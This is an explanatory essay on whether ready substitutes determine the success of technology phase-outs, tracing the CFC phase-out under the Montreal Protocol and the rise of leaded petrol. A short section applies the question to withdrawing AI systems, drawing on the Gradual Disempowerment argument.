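# Do Substitutes Decide Whether a Technology Can Be Phased Out? From CFCs and Leaded Petrol to AI

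## What is the claim about substitutes and phase-outs?

A phase-out is the planned ending of a product's or system's use, usually by law and in stages. Two well-known examples are the phase-outs of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and of leaded petrol, whose additive stopped engines from knocking but put lead into the air. Both products have almost disappeared from ordinary use. A common explanation is that substitutes were ready, so nobody had to give up much. In August 2002 the New York Times wrote that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against CFCs, had succeeded "in large part, because substitutes for the harmful chemicals were readily available". The economist Eugenie Dugoua quotes this line in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023) and disputes it.

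Spray cans fit the explanation well. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols by 1978, and manufacturers could sell the same deodorant in a pump bottle. Dugoua describes such early moves as practically free because they required no serious research.

A product's function is the job it does for its users, which for the spray can was to deliver a fine mist. A substitute is whatever does that job once the product is gone. A drop-in substitute fits existing equipment and routines without changes, as a new gas would have done if it had worked in the same cans on the same filling lines. A not-in-kind substitute, such as the pump, meets the same need in a different way. How much this difference matters depends on the installed base, meaning the equipment, contracts and routines that people have already built around the old product. For example, a household empties a spray can in weeks but keeps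 a refrigerator for years.

### Three readings of the claim

People use the claim to mean different things, and evidence against one meaning may not count against another. The necessary reading is that a phase-out cannot succeed without a substitute, and the sufficient reading is that it will succeed once there is one. The main-cause reading is that substitutes matter more than any other factor, which allows for some phase-outs that succeed without a substitute and some that fail despite having one.

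Politicians tend to treat these claims as one. In 2017 President Emmanuel Macron declared that France would ban the weedkiller glyphosate "as soon as alternatives have been found", which implies both that a ban must wait for an alternative and that a ban will follow once there is one. Sorting cases by whether a substitute was ready and whether the phase-out succeeded lets us check each claim separately.

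| | Phase-out succeeded | Phase-out failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitute ready** | Fits all three readings | Refutes the sufficient reading |
| **No substitute ready** | Refutes the necessary reading | Fits all three readings |

The main-cause reading is a claim about proportions, so no single case can refute it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments attempt twenty phase-outs. Eight of the ten with a ready substitute succeed, as do seven of the ten without one, so having a substitute makes little difference. Suppose also that twelve of the twenty laws carry a trade penalty, and that all twelve of those phase-outs succeed, compared with three of the other eight. The penalty would then be a much better candidate for the main cause, even though most of the successful phase-outs had a substitute.

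A list of famous successes is therefore weak evidence. CFCs and leaded petrol both belong in the left-hand column, and testing the sufficient reading requires failures, which that column doesn't contain. The research is skewed in a similar way. *Phase-out*, by Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues, reviewed 870 publications from 1970 to 2021 and found that scholars tend to study a few targets, such as coal, nuclear power and ozone-depleting substances.

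Governments also choose what to phase out. Economic models that Dugoua discusses predict that countries will sign an environmental treaty only when compliance costs them little. If so, few governments will attempt a phase-out without an available substitute, and the bottom row of the table will stay nearly empty. Substitutes would then seem to determine whether phase-outs succeed, when they had only determined which ones governments attempted.

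Two conventions make the table usable. First, each entry is a use rather than a product, because one product may serve many functions and have a ready substitute for only some of them. CFCs in deodorant and CFCs in air conditioning are separate entries. Exemptions allow a banned product to stay in use where no acceptable substitute exists, so an exempted use counts as one that the phase-out has not yet reached. Second, a phase-out counts as a success only if the use ends and does not resume. Sweden adopted a nuclear phase-out and later reversed it, so whether it seemed a success would depend on the year in which someone judged it.

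### When is a substitute ready?

Much of the disagreement about particular cases is over what counts as a "ready" substitute. A substitute typically starts out working in a laboratory. Somebody must then test whether it is safe, a firm must learn to make it at scale, engineers must fit it to users' existing equipment, and the price must fall to what those users can afford. A substitute can stall at any of these stages. Chemists had known for decades about many of the molecules that eventually replaced CFCs, but they still had to establish how toxic the compounds were and how they behaved in working machines. Two historians could therefore disagree about whether such a molecule was available in 1987 without either being wrong.

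The incandescent light bulb shows how late the last stages can come. When the European Union moved against the bulb in the mid-2000s, other lamps were already on sale, but a substitute that households would accept without complaint arrived only after the ban. In *Technologies in Decline* (2023), edited by Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues, the sociologist Zahar Koretsky finds that the controversy ended only when LED lamps matched the old bulb on safety, light quality, ease of use, familiar looks and price.

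So a definition of readiness has to include a date as well as a stage. If the date is the day the last user gives up the old product, nearly every successful phase-out will have had a substitute, and the necessary reading becomes close to a truism. Using the day a government commits to the rule makes the test more demanding, because officials and firms do not yet know how the research will turn out and the claim could be wrong.

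The date also matters because a substitute that appears after a ban may be a result of the ban. Economists use the term induced innovation for research that firms undertake because a rule or a price has made the old way costly. Dugoua finds that patents on CFC substitutes rose sharply only after the 1987 treaty. A study of Germany's energy transition, which Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom discuss in Koretsky and Stegmaier's collection, found that phase-out policies raised manufacturers' spending on new technologies by far more than other policies did. Where this happens, the substitute is part of how the ban works and shouldn't be counted as a separate cause. The necessary reading could still hold in a weaker form, since the ban might have collapsed if the research had failed.

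### What the research on phase-outs says about alternatives

Scholars of technology have studied how inventions spread far more than how they end. Koretsky complains that much of the older literature equates decline with substitution, which assumes that a technology ends only when another replaces it. Rinscheid, Trencher and Rosenbloom reviewed 868 publications and concluded that there is still no widely accepted theory of phase-out. Individual cases are more informative than this general literature.

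Farm pesticides are a difficult case for the view that a substitute is enough for a phase-out, because biological pest control has grown in Argentina and Brazil without a collapse in pesticide use. Biological control uses insects, fungi or bacteria in place of synthetic chemicals, and researchers have worked on it since the late nineteenth century. Frédéric Goulet, a researcher on agricultural innovation, studied its recent growth in both countries. Argentina adopted policies to promote it in 2013 and Brazil did so in 2019, but officials presented it as a complement to chemicals rather than a rival. Large pesticide companies bought local biocontrol firms. In 2019 Brazil's producers of biocontrol products and chemical pesticides joined a single trade association, one of whose directors told Goulet that "one technology is not going to replace the other".

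That is good evidence that substitutes do not displace a product by themselves. It is weaker evidence that a phase-out can fail even when a substitute is available, because neither government was attempting a phase-out. Biocontrol was also not fully ready as a substitute. It kills pests more slowly and less completely than chemicals do, it is fragile in storage and transport, and a strain that works in one climate may not work in another.

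Cloud seeding, the practice of scattering particles into clouds to bring on rain, is a contrasting case. American projects received generous public funding for some 25 years after the Second World War, until the press revealed that the military had used the technique in Vietnam. A 1977 treaty banned military use, and funding fell quickly. No competing technology was available to replace cloud seeding, and by 2010 the area seeded in the United States was at least twice as large as at the earlier peak. Koretsky contrasts this with the light bulb and a Soviet computer called the Ural, which both faced a competitor and declined, and suggests that alternatives may matter a great deal.

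Three cases are weak evidence, and the cloud-seeding case is less clear-cut than it looks. The treaty covered only military seeding, so the civilian revival reversed a loss of funding and did not violate a ban. Koretsky also offers a second explanation, which is that small private and state projects had preserved the skills of cloud seeding, whereas the Ural's engineers had moved on or retired.

Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021) take a middle position in *From terminating to transforming*. They argue that whether and how fast a system can change depends jointly on the availability of alternatives and on how far the system has already lost its stability. In their example, alternatives helped push coal out of British electricity generation, but so did a government commitment, emission rules and a carbon price. Turnheim and Geels (2012) reach a compatible view in *Regime destabilisation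 as the flipside of energy transitions*, which treats the decline of the British coal industry between 1913 and 1997 as a technical, economic, political and cultural process at once. Their companion study of the years to 1967, *The destabilisation of existing regimes* (2013), traces how outside pressures built up, how the industry responded and how commitment to the old arrangements gradually weakened.

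Anyone who credits substitutes with a successful phase-out therefore has to rule out other explanations. One is the strength of the rule. Regulations, binding treaties and mandatory standards dominate the literature that Trencher and colleagues reviewed, but they caution that little is known about which instruments work best, and how often an instrument is mentioned doesn't show how well it works. Another is industry interests. Governments have been most likely to announce an end to petrol cars where they saw a competitive advantage in electric ones, while nuclear, fossil-fuel, agrochemical and vehicle companies have delayed or derailed phase-outs that threatened them. A third is trade penalties, which may explain much of the Montreal Protocol's success, since it restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries that had not joined. A fourth is public alarm, such as the fear of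 nuclear power that followed the Fukushima accident in 2011.

These causes are hard to separate from substitutes. A company that owns the patent on a replacement has a reason to lobby for the ban, and a trade penalty gives companies an incentive to look for a replacement.

### Why the claim matters for AI

The Montreal Protocol is still a standard reference in debates about global environmental problems. People who want limits on artificial intelligence also cite it as proof that a society can reverse course after a technology has spread. If the necessary reading is right, and a phase-out requires a substitute, the precedent applies to an AI system only where something else can do the system's work. That substitute must be either another AI system or a human fallback, meaning people who can perform the function when the automated system fails or is withdrawn.

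*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies, states and cultures as AI replaces them. These systems have always needed human labour and thought, and that need has kept them roughly responsive to human interests, beyond anything voters or consumers deliberately do. As AI becomes a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, the need shrinks and human influence shrinks with it. According to the paper, this could happen without a sudden seizure of power, and the loss could become "effectively irreversible".

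Kulveit and colleagues' thesis concerns influence over whole societies, but several of its steps bear on whether people could take back a single function from AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to competitors that do not, so it cannot easily withdraw its AI systems alone. An AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms and individuals also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, even before the machines have done so. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it reinforces itself because a shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. Finally, a state that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens, and companies enriched by AI can spend money on shaping policy, so the government may have lost much of its motive to enact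 a phase-out.

All of this is reasoning from incentives, supported by analogies to cases such as oil states, which depend little on their taxpayers. It does not establish how fast people lose a skill or how long they need to recover it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A government that could withdraw AI from important functions might also be able to interrupt that progress, so the scenario partly assumes that governments will not try or will fail.

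Even so, anticipatory disinvestment makes AI different from the chemical cases. Chemists had to make the replacements for CFCs ready for use. With AI, the substitute is often people who can already do the job when the system takes it over, but who may no longer be able to do it by the time a government wants the system gone. Something similar happened in nuclear power after the Soviet collapse. Koretsky recounts how operators in Eastern Europe left for more prosperous places, and one power station no longer had enough skilled staff to run all its reactors.

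## Were substitutes for CFCs ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed?

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, substitutes for CFCs were already on sale for some uses and years away for others. Deodorant makers could switch to another propellant at once, but refrigerator makers had to wait because no company yet produced the replacement fluid commercially. Scholars who disagree about the treaty accept most of these facts but dispute whether governments agreed because substitutes were close at hand, or whether firms developed the substitutes because governments had agreed.

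### Why the replacements had to resemble CFCs

A CFC molecule contains only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and two colleagues at General Motors chose these compounds as cooling fluids for refrigerators because the earlier fluids were toxic or flammable and CFCs were neither. CFCs also did not corrode metal, cost little to make and boiled at low temperatures. Refrigerators need a fluid with a low boiling point because they absorb heat by letting the liquid boil, then compress the vapour so that it condenses and can boil again. Over the following decades DuPont and other producers found other uses for CFCs, such as propelling the contents of spray cans, blowing the bubbles in plastic foam and cleaning circuit boards. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also lets them drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees chlorine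 that destroys ozone.

Engineers design a compressor and its pipework around the pressures of a particular fluid, so chemists looked for molecules that behaved like CFCs but contained less chlorine. Dugoua gives the example of CFC-12, the usual fluid in refrigerators and car air conditioners, which has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) keep some chlorine and do less damage to ozone than CFCs, while hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain none. The search was narrow, and everybody in the industry knew where to look. In 1987 factories were making only two of the serious candidates, HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small one.

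The resemblance mattered only where a machine depended on those physical properties. Hairspray and circuit-board cleaning did not require a fluorinated chemical.

### From the 1974 warning to a full ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their theory that CFCs would destroy stratospheric ozone, and they called for a boycott and a ban of CFC sprays. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American shoppers cut their demand for aerosols by more than half before their government acted. SC Johnson, a maker of household products, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and rivals began to advertise hydrocarbon sprays, pumps, roll-ons and sticks. Almost every American company had switched by the time US agencies banned nonessential CFC aerosols in 1978, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes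 for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), a history by Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, who worked on the ozone treaty. The new propellants were so much cheaper that Mexico's aerosol industry switched too.

Most of Europe kept its CFC sprays. European manufacturers said they had no alternative, although the aerosols they sold in the United States contained no CFCs. West Germany called for a ban across the European Community but failed to get one. In 1987 cosmetic and convenience sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by the damage each one does. A cheap substitute had been on sale for a decade by then, but without a rule against CFC sprays, it was not enough to end their use in Europe.

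CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all proved too toxic or too costly, as Maxwell and Briscoe report in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a freeze on the remaining uses of CFCs, but industry blocked it. The Reagan administration, which took office the next year, disliked regulation. New scientific reports then lowered the forecast of ozone loss from 10% or more to between 2% and 4%. Manufacturers estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they stopped work on them around 1981. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

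In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was collapsing every spring. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls, and DuPont announced the same change of policy. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, counts the chemical industry's move from opposition to support among the reasons for the treaty's success. Formal negotiations opened that December. The United States wanted a 95% cut and the European Community wanted a freeze. The treaty they signed nine months later required industrial countries to halve their CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, a related group of fire-fighting chemicals, from 1992. It gave developing countries more time.

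Governments did not agree to end the production of CFCs until 1990, when they met in London and set a deadline of 2000, with a few uses exempted. In Copenhagen in 1992 they tightened the rules again and brought HCFCs under control. Dugoua calculates that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

### The argument that the treaty was cheap

Sunstein argues that the United States pushed for the treaty because it stood to gain far more than it would pay. The EPA put the American cost of the protocol at $21 billion and the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at $3,575 billion. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits to Americans would have been $1,373 billion. Sunstein also writes that American industry changed its position in 1986 "apparently as a result of significant progress in producing safe substitutes". Dugoua places the economist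 Geoffrey Heal on the same side of the argument.

The cost-benefit figures support this view less than they seem to. The benefits were about 170 times the costs, so signing would have made sense for the United States even if compliance had cost a hundred times as much. President Reagan's economic advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs using either the EPA's or industry's cost estimates. With a margin that wide, the figures can't show that anyone needed a substitute to be ready. Low costs probably mattered more politically, since, as Sunstein points out, they gave companies and consumers little reason to resist.

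In 1994 Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, made a more general case for the low-cost view. In his model, as Dugoua summarises it, each country decides whether to pay for cutting pollution, and every country shares the benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 countries and that eliminating a tonne of CFCs is worth $1 to each of them. If this costs $60, the world gains $40, but the country that pays is $59 worse off. That country will be tempted to leave the cutting to others, and no world government can hold it to a promise. If it costs 50 cents, every country will do it anyway, and a treaty adds almost nothing. Barrett found that treaties without an outside enforcer attract many members only in conditions close to this second case. On this theory, a treaty that nearly every country joined must have cost them little.

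Many countries cut their CFCs earlier and further than the protocol required, which fits the model, because governments would do this if they found the cuts cheap. But Sunstein concedes in a footnote that they may have moved early because the treaty was coming, and that the treaty may have spurred new technology. The treaty also restricted trade with non-members, which made it expensive to stay out, and Barrett himself later suggested that these restrictions had solved the problem of enforcement. The model also assumes that the cost of cutting pollution stays fixed over time, which Dugoua challenges.

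Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, gave the opposite account to the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*. He said the 1987 targets were "initially beyond the reach of best-available technologies", though not unrealistic, and that setting them showed companies that research into alternatives would now be profitable. Throughout the talks, European, Japanese and Soviet officials had insisted that alternatives did not exist, cost too much or would not work. Edward Parson's history of the ozone regime, on which Dugoua relies, also supports Benedick's account, because it describes producers abandoning their research when they saw no sign of regulation. Benedick had a reason to credit a treaty he had negotiated, and Dugoua notes that his book backs the claim only with articles from a newspaper and a trade magazine.

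### What firms did after 1987

When DuPont changed its mind in 1986, its European competitors feared that the Americans had already made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty that would give them the market. If so, the inventions should appear in patent records soon after the signing.

Dugoua's study, printed in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, is the first to look for CFC substitutes systematically. It counts the patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 candidate molecules. Twelve come from an industry-financed report of December 1988 on possible substitutes, and the other two from later histories. Dugoua searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million articles for every name of each molecule (HCFC-22 has 39 other names), and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. The figures below are from the text dated 18 June 2023, three days before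 the journal accepted it.

A rise after 1987 might only mean that chemists were doing more research overall. Dugoua therefore compared the CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law classes as harmful to health and the environment. Many of the same industries use these pollutants, but the ozone treaty did not affect them. Dugoua picked the 28 pollutants whose counts had moved most like those of the substitutes before 1987. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the rise for the pollutants from the rise for the substitutes over the same years.

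Before the treaty, the average candidate substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison, a rise of almost 400%. Up to 1995, it also appeared in about 13 more articles a year, on a base of 2.2. Dugoua's introduction gives this increase as 500% and the results section as 576%; the underlying numbers match the second figure. The rise becomes statistically clear in 1989 for patents and 1990 for articles, a plausible delay if most of the work began after the signing.

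These percentages may be too high. Nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one candidate, so the method counts some inventions more than once. If patents after 1987 listed more candidates on average, the count would have risen faster than the number of inventions. Dugoua's second method avoids this problem by counting a patent once if it mentions any of the 14 candidates. It then estimates what would have happened without the treaty, using a weighted combination of air pollutants whose counts closely tracked those of the substitutes up to 1985. This synthetic control gives about 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, or rises of 135% and 177%.

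Even the lower estimates are large, but firms were under heavy pressure. Two researchers had calculated in 1983 that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. Price rises can induce innovation, an idea that goes back to the economist John Hicks in 1932, and a 135% increase in patents is a moderate response to a rise of that size. Dugoua finds it broadly in line with how inventors have reacted to energy prices.

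To test the suspicion that companies were hiding finished substitutes, Dugoua looked at the patents month by month. The treaty would have made such a substitute suddenly valuable, so any firm that had one would have hurried to file before a rival did. Instead, filings rose gradually, and most of the patents of DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, date from after 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented on CFC substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers account for 43% of the patents. Secrecy would also have been difficult because chemical companies had to test new solvents and refrigerants with their customers. But the suspicion had some basis. In the weeks after the signing, both DuPont and Allied filed patents that later inventors cited heavily, which Dugoua takes as a sign that they had a head start on some technologies.

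It is harder to separate the treaty's effect from that of other events that affected CFCs. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists confirmed that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, over populated regions as well as Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making them. Nothing similar happened to the comparison chemicals. Dugoua acknowledges that the estimates also include the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that put them into force. The choice of molecules may also inflate the result, because they came from a late 1988 list that probably favoured those firms had already started to pursue.

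Dugoua also checks whether pressure from consumers could explain the rise in patents. Six of the candidate substitutes went only into products that shoppers never see, such as industrial chillers, and patents on almost all of these also rose sharply. But strict American regulation could have had the same effect without a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe report that in 1986 DuPont's environmental manager thought such regulation was inevitable unless industry took decisive action. There is strong evidence that the prospect of binding limits set off the research, but weaker evidence that the limits had to come from a treaty.

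### How HFC-134a became a refrigerant

DuPont identified HFC-134a, the compound that eventually replaced CFC-12, as a substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet. Its vapour pressure is close to that of CFC-12, so it suited machines of a similar design. Inventors filed only about one patent a year that mentioned it before 1987, but about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

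Much of the work was testing. Chemical producers set up two joint programmes, one to test whether the new compounds were toxic and the other to study what happened to them in the atmosphere. Pooling their money let the producers avoid duplicating experiments and hire scientists whom regulators already trusted.

To design cooling systems, engineers also needed data on each fluid's density, heat capacity and behaviour under pressure. Mark McLinden, an engineer at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, recalls the search for substitutes in the NIST memoir *Refrigerants to the Rescue*. In early 1987 his group listed what an ideal refrigerant would need and began to work through the alternatives. It finished the resulting paper on the day governments signed the treaty. McLinden then measured the properties of the new fluids, and the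 results grew into a database that refrigeration engineers still use.

Lubrication was another difficulty. Compressor oil travels around the cooling circuit with the refrigerant, and HFC-134a does not mix well with the mineral oils that had worked with CFC-12. Carmakers and repair associations ran joint projects to check which lubricants and materials could withstand the new refrigerant. Dugoua finds that lubricants barely appeared in patents on CFC substitutes before 1987 but became an important category afterwards. HFC-134a was therefore not a drop-in substitute, and owners of old cars could not simply refill their air conditioners with it.

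Then somebody had to build the factories. Each of the new chemicals required an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, which made little sense without customers, and carmakers could hardly redesign their products around a fluid that nobody sold. The carmakers committed themselves first. They announced jointly that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as it became available, although regulators had not finished approving it and no plant was producing it commercially. Andersen and colleagues write that this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest long before the treaty would have required it. Since the mid-1990s, according to NIST, virtually all new household refrigerators and car air conditioners have used HFC-134a. (It is also a strong greenhouse gas, which later became a problem of its own.)

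The price that had stopped the research in 1981 mattered very little to consumers. An expert team the EPA assembled in 1987 expected the new chemicals to cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, and Maxwell and Briscoe give projected selling prices of five to ten times. CFCs then cost about $1.50 a kilogram. If a refrigerator holds 200 grams of fluid, CFC-12 added 30 cents to its cost and a fluid ten times as expensive would add $3, a difference few buyers would notice. But without a rule that also bound its competitors, a manufacturer had no reason to pay ten times as much for a fluid that cooled no better.

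HFC-134a was also a lucky case because it could replace CFC-12 on its own. When governments later moved to phase out HCFC-22, the refrigerant used in home air conditioners, researchers at NIST found no single chemical that could replace it, and the industry had to use a blend.

### Where the old uses went

Most former uses never needed an HFC. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to fluorinated chemicals. In the other 85%, people had switched to not-in-kind substitutes, sealed and recycled the chemicals so that less escaped, or given up products they could do without. They do not break down the 85% any further. Their estimate covers halons and other substances as well as CFCs, and it describes the end of the process, when HCFCs were being phased out. Fluorinated chemicals had a bigger role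 in the early years. Around 1990 DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs alone.

| Use of CFCs | What was available in September 1987 | What took over |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic and household sprays | Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps and sticks, on sale for about a decade | The same products |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22, in production but not yet approved in the US for this use | HCFC-22 from 1988, then hydrocarbons |
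| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based methods, still in development | Water-based cleaning, or processes that need no cleaning |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioners | HFC-134a, a known compound that no plant produced commercially | HFC-134a in new machines, recycled CFC-12 in many old ones |

DuPont had hoped to develop a drop-in replacement for CFC-113, the solvent used to clean circuit boards and the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, but its customers in the electronics industry surprised it by finding their own alternatives. AT&T, working with a small Florida company, announced a cleaner made from citrus fruit. Other firms found ways to solder boards that needed no cleaning, partly by following engineers at Ford's factory in São Paulo, who had made a less corrosive soldering flux from local plants. The environmental manager of one large electronics company told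 Maxwell and Briscoe that "the writing was on the wall" and that it had seemed better to change at the company's own pace.

Recycling covered much of the shortfall for machines already in use. In 1987 the EPA's experts had estimated that recovering and reusing CFCs would be cheaper and quicker to start than making the new chemicals. In 1988 carmakers, equipment suppliers and environmental groups worked with the agency on equipment that captured CFC-12 during air-conditioner repairs. Suppliers sold more than $2 billion worth of the equipment within a year.

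Dugoua's count misses most of this because it tracks only the 14 chemicals. A patent on a soldering process that leaves nothing to clean would be counted only if it mentioned one of those chemicals. So although the count is a good guide to research on chemical replacements, it shows little about how industry as a whole got rid of CFCs.

### Substitutes that negotiators expected

Patents also measure effort, not readiness. A patent shows that somebody did some work and thought it worth protecting. Once a market appeared, a firm would have patented one application after another whether its refrigerant was nearly finished or it was starting almost from nothing. The most cited patents in Dugoua's collection come from the drug industry and have little to do with refrigeration. The most cited of all describes an asthma spray that uses HFC-134a as its propellant.

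Companies' requests at the time are better evidence of whether substitutes were ready. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when the EPA was proposing ten, and it would have had little reason to ask for that if it had finished substitutes to sell. When DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, its customers worried about who would supply CFCs for the billions of dollars' worth of equipment that still ran on them.

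By 1987, however, industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, and Maxwell and Briscoe judge that this greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. They explain that DuPont was willing to support limits because CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become low-margin products, and it expected to earn more from specialised replacements that few rivals could make, provided that governments created a market for them. According to Dugoua, the 1987 targets reflected what industry thought it could manage with enough investment in research.

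Countries could also largely meet the first target with what they already had. Eliminating the remaining cosmetic sprays would have achieved most of a 50% cut, and recycling and more careful use could have achieved much of the rest. So the 1987 signing is a weaker counterexample to the necessary reading than Dugoua's results might suggest. The London agreement of 1990 is a stronger one. Governments committed to ending CFC production entirely, including for refrigeration. Earlier that year, DuPont had told the US Congress that without HCFCs, which also damage ozone, there would not be enough of the other substitutes for refrigeration and air conditioning. The delegates in London had good reason to expect a satisfactory substitute, but they did not yet have one at the scale they needed.

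To explain how governments got from one agreement to the next, Dugoua changes Barrett's model so that each round of cuts lowers the cost of the following round. In the invented example of 100 countries, suppose that the first half of all CFC use costs 50 cents a tonne to eliminate and the second half costs $60. The first treaty will cover only the cheap half. But complying with it makes firms experiment, and if what they learn brings the cost of the second half below $1 a tonne, the same governments can agree to eliminate that half too.

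This matches the sequence from Montreal to London and Copenhagen, but the model assumes that firms will learn, and Dugoua measures patents and articles rather than costs. Sunstein and Benedick, who disagree about much else, both report that costs were lower than forecast. Nobody could have been sure of that in 1987. If HFC-134a had failed its toxicity tests, the delegates in London would have had much less reason to promise a full ban, and the treaty might have stopped at a 50% cut.

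## Why did leaded petrol last so long when substitutes were known?

Chemical companies did most of their work on CFC substitutes after governments had begun to set limits. By contrast, engineers knew of several substitutes for lead before leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and drivers in some countries already used them, but American regulators did not start to remove lead until the 1970s. Leaded petrol is therefore a good test of the sufficient reading, the claim that a phase-out will succeed once a substitute exists.

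### What lead did in an engine

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and then lights it with a spark. Higher compression gets more power from each gallon, but with poor fuel some of the mixture ignites too early. This early ignition, called knock, makes a metallic rattle, wastes fuel and can burn out the pistons. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock.

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who later worked on CFCs, found that tiny amounts of tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, that two to four grams, costing about a penny, would treat a gallon. The historian of science Mike Sutton explains that the lead fouled spark plugs and valves, so Midgley added bromine and chlorine compounds that carried it out through the exhaust. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New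 Jersey founded the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature.

### What else could stop knock

The main alternatives had to be added in much larger amounts than lead. In *ETHYL*, Kovarik (2003) compares three grams of the lead compound with a pint and a half of ethanol (ordinary alcohol), or 15 to 20% of a gallon. Benzene, which producers then got from coal, worked at a concentration of about 40%. Refiners could also choose crude oils that gave better petrol, or use heat to crack heavy molecules into lighter ones.

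Midgley knew about these options. In October 1921 he drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol with 30% alcohol, and told a meeting of engineers that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". Five months after discovering the lead additive, he still called alcohol the fuel of the future. American geologists expected oil to run short within decades, and General Motors saw lead partly as a way to let carmakers build high-compression engines that could later switch to alcohol. France began to require alcohol in most petrol in 1923, and a US Commerce Department report of May 1925 found such blends in routine use in about two dozen industrial nations.

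The company's official position changed after October 1924, when workers making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate and five died. Kovarik counts 17 deaths across that plant and one of DuPont's. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol. The following April, Midgley told the American Chemical Society that lead was "the only material available" for the purpose. At a federal conference in May 1925, Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The organisers had planned to hear from inventors of other additives, but closed the conference after one day without doing so. Four months later, Howard wrote privately to Midgley's superior, Charles Kettering, listing three kinds of substitute that were already on the market. One of them, a benzene blend, sold so well around Baltimore that Standard Oil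 could not withdraw it.

Kovarik bases much of this on about 80 boxes of Midgley's papers, which General Motors released in 1991. Needleman and Gee give the same account in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, written for the European Environment Agency, but Kovarik wrote their section on alcohol, so the two accounts are not independent on this point.

### Why lead won

Nobody could patent ethanol, and anyone with a crop and a still could make it. Sutton quotes a 1919 letter in which Howard, then a patent lawyer, told Standard Oil that a producer with exclusive rights to an anti-knock fuel "could absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". In 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded petrol could make up a fifth of American petrol sales and earn a profit of three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

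Ethyl also made it hard for dealers to sell anything else. By the mid-1930s its additive was in at least 70% of American petrol. Ethyl refused to supply wholesalers who cut prices or sold blends containing alcohol or benzene, and about 2,000 of the 12,000 wholesalers had no licence from Ethyl. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case in 1937 and won it in the Supreme Court in 1940, but by then the best-known alcohol brand was off the market.

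Research on the health effects of leaded petrol might have changed the outcome, but for forty years almost nobody outside the industry did any. After the 1925 conference Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months they examined 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, and in January 1926 they reported "no good grounds" for a ban. They also warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and asked the government to continue the research, but it did not. One member, C. E. A. Winslow of Yale, also wanted the search for other additives to continue, but the final report left this out. Sales resumed that spring, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

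Most of the later research came from Robert Kehoe, who ran a university laboratory with industry money and was also Ethyl's medical director. He found lead in everyone he tested, including farmers in a remote Mexican village, and concluded that it was natural and harmless at those levels. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe had been comparing one contaminated group with another.

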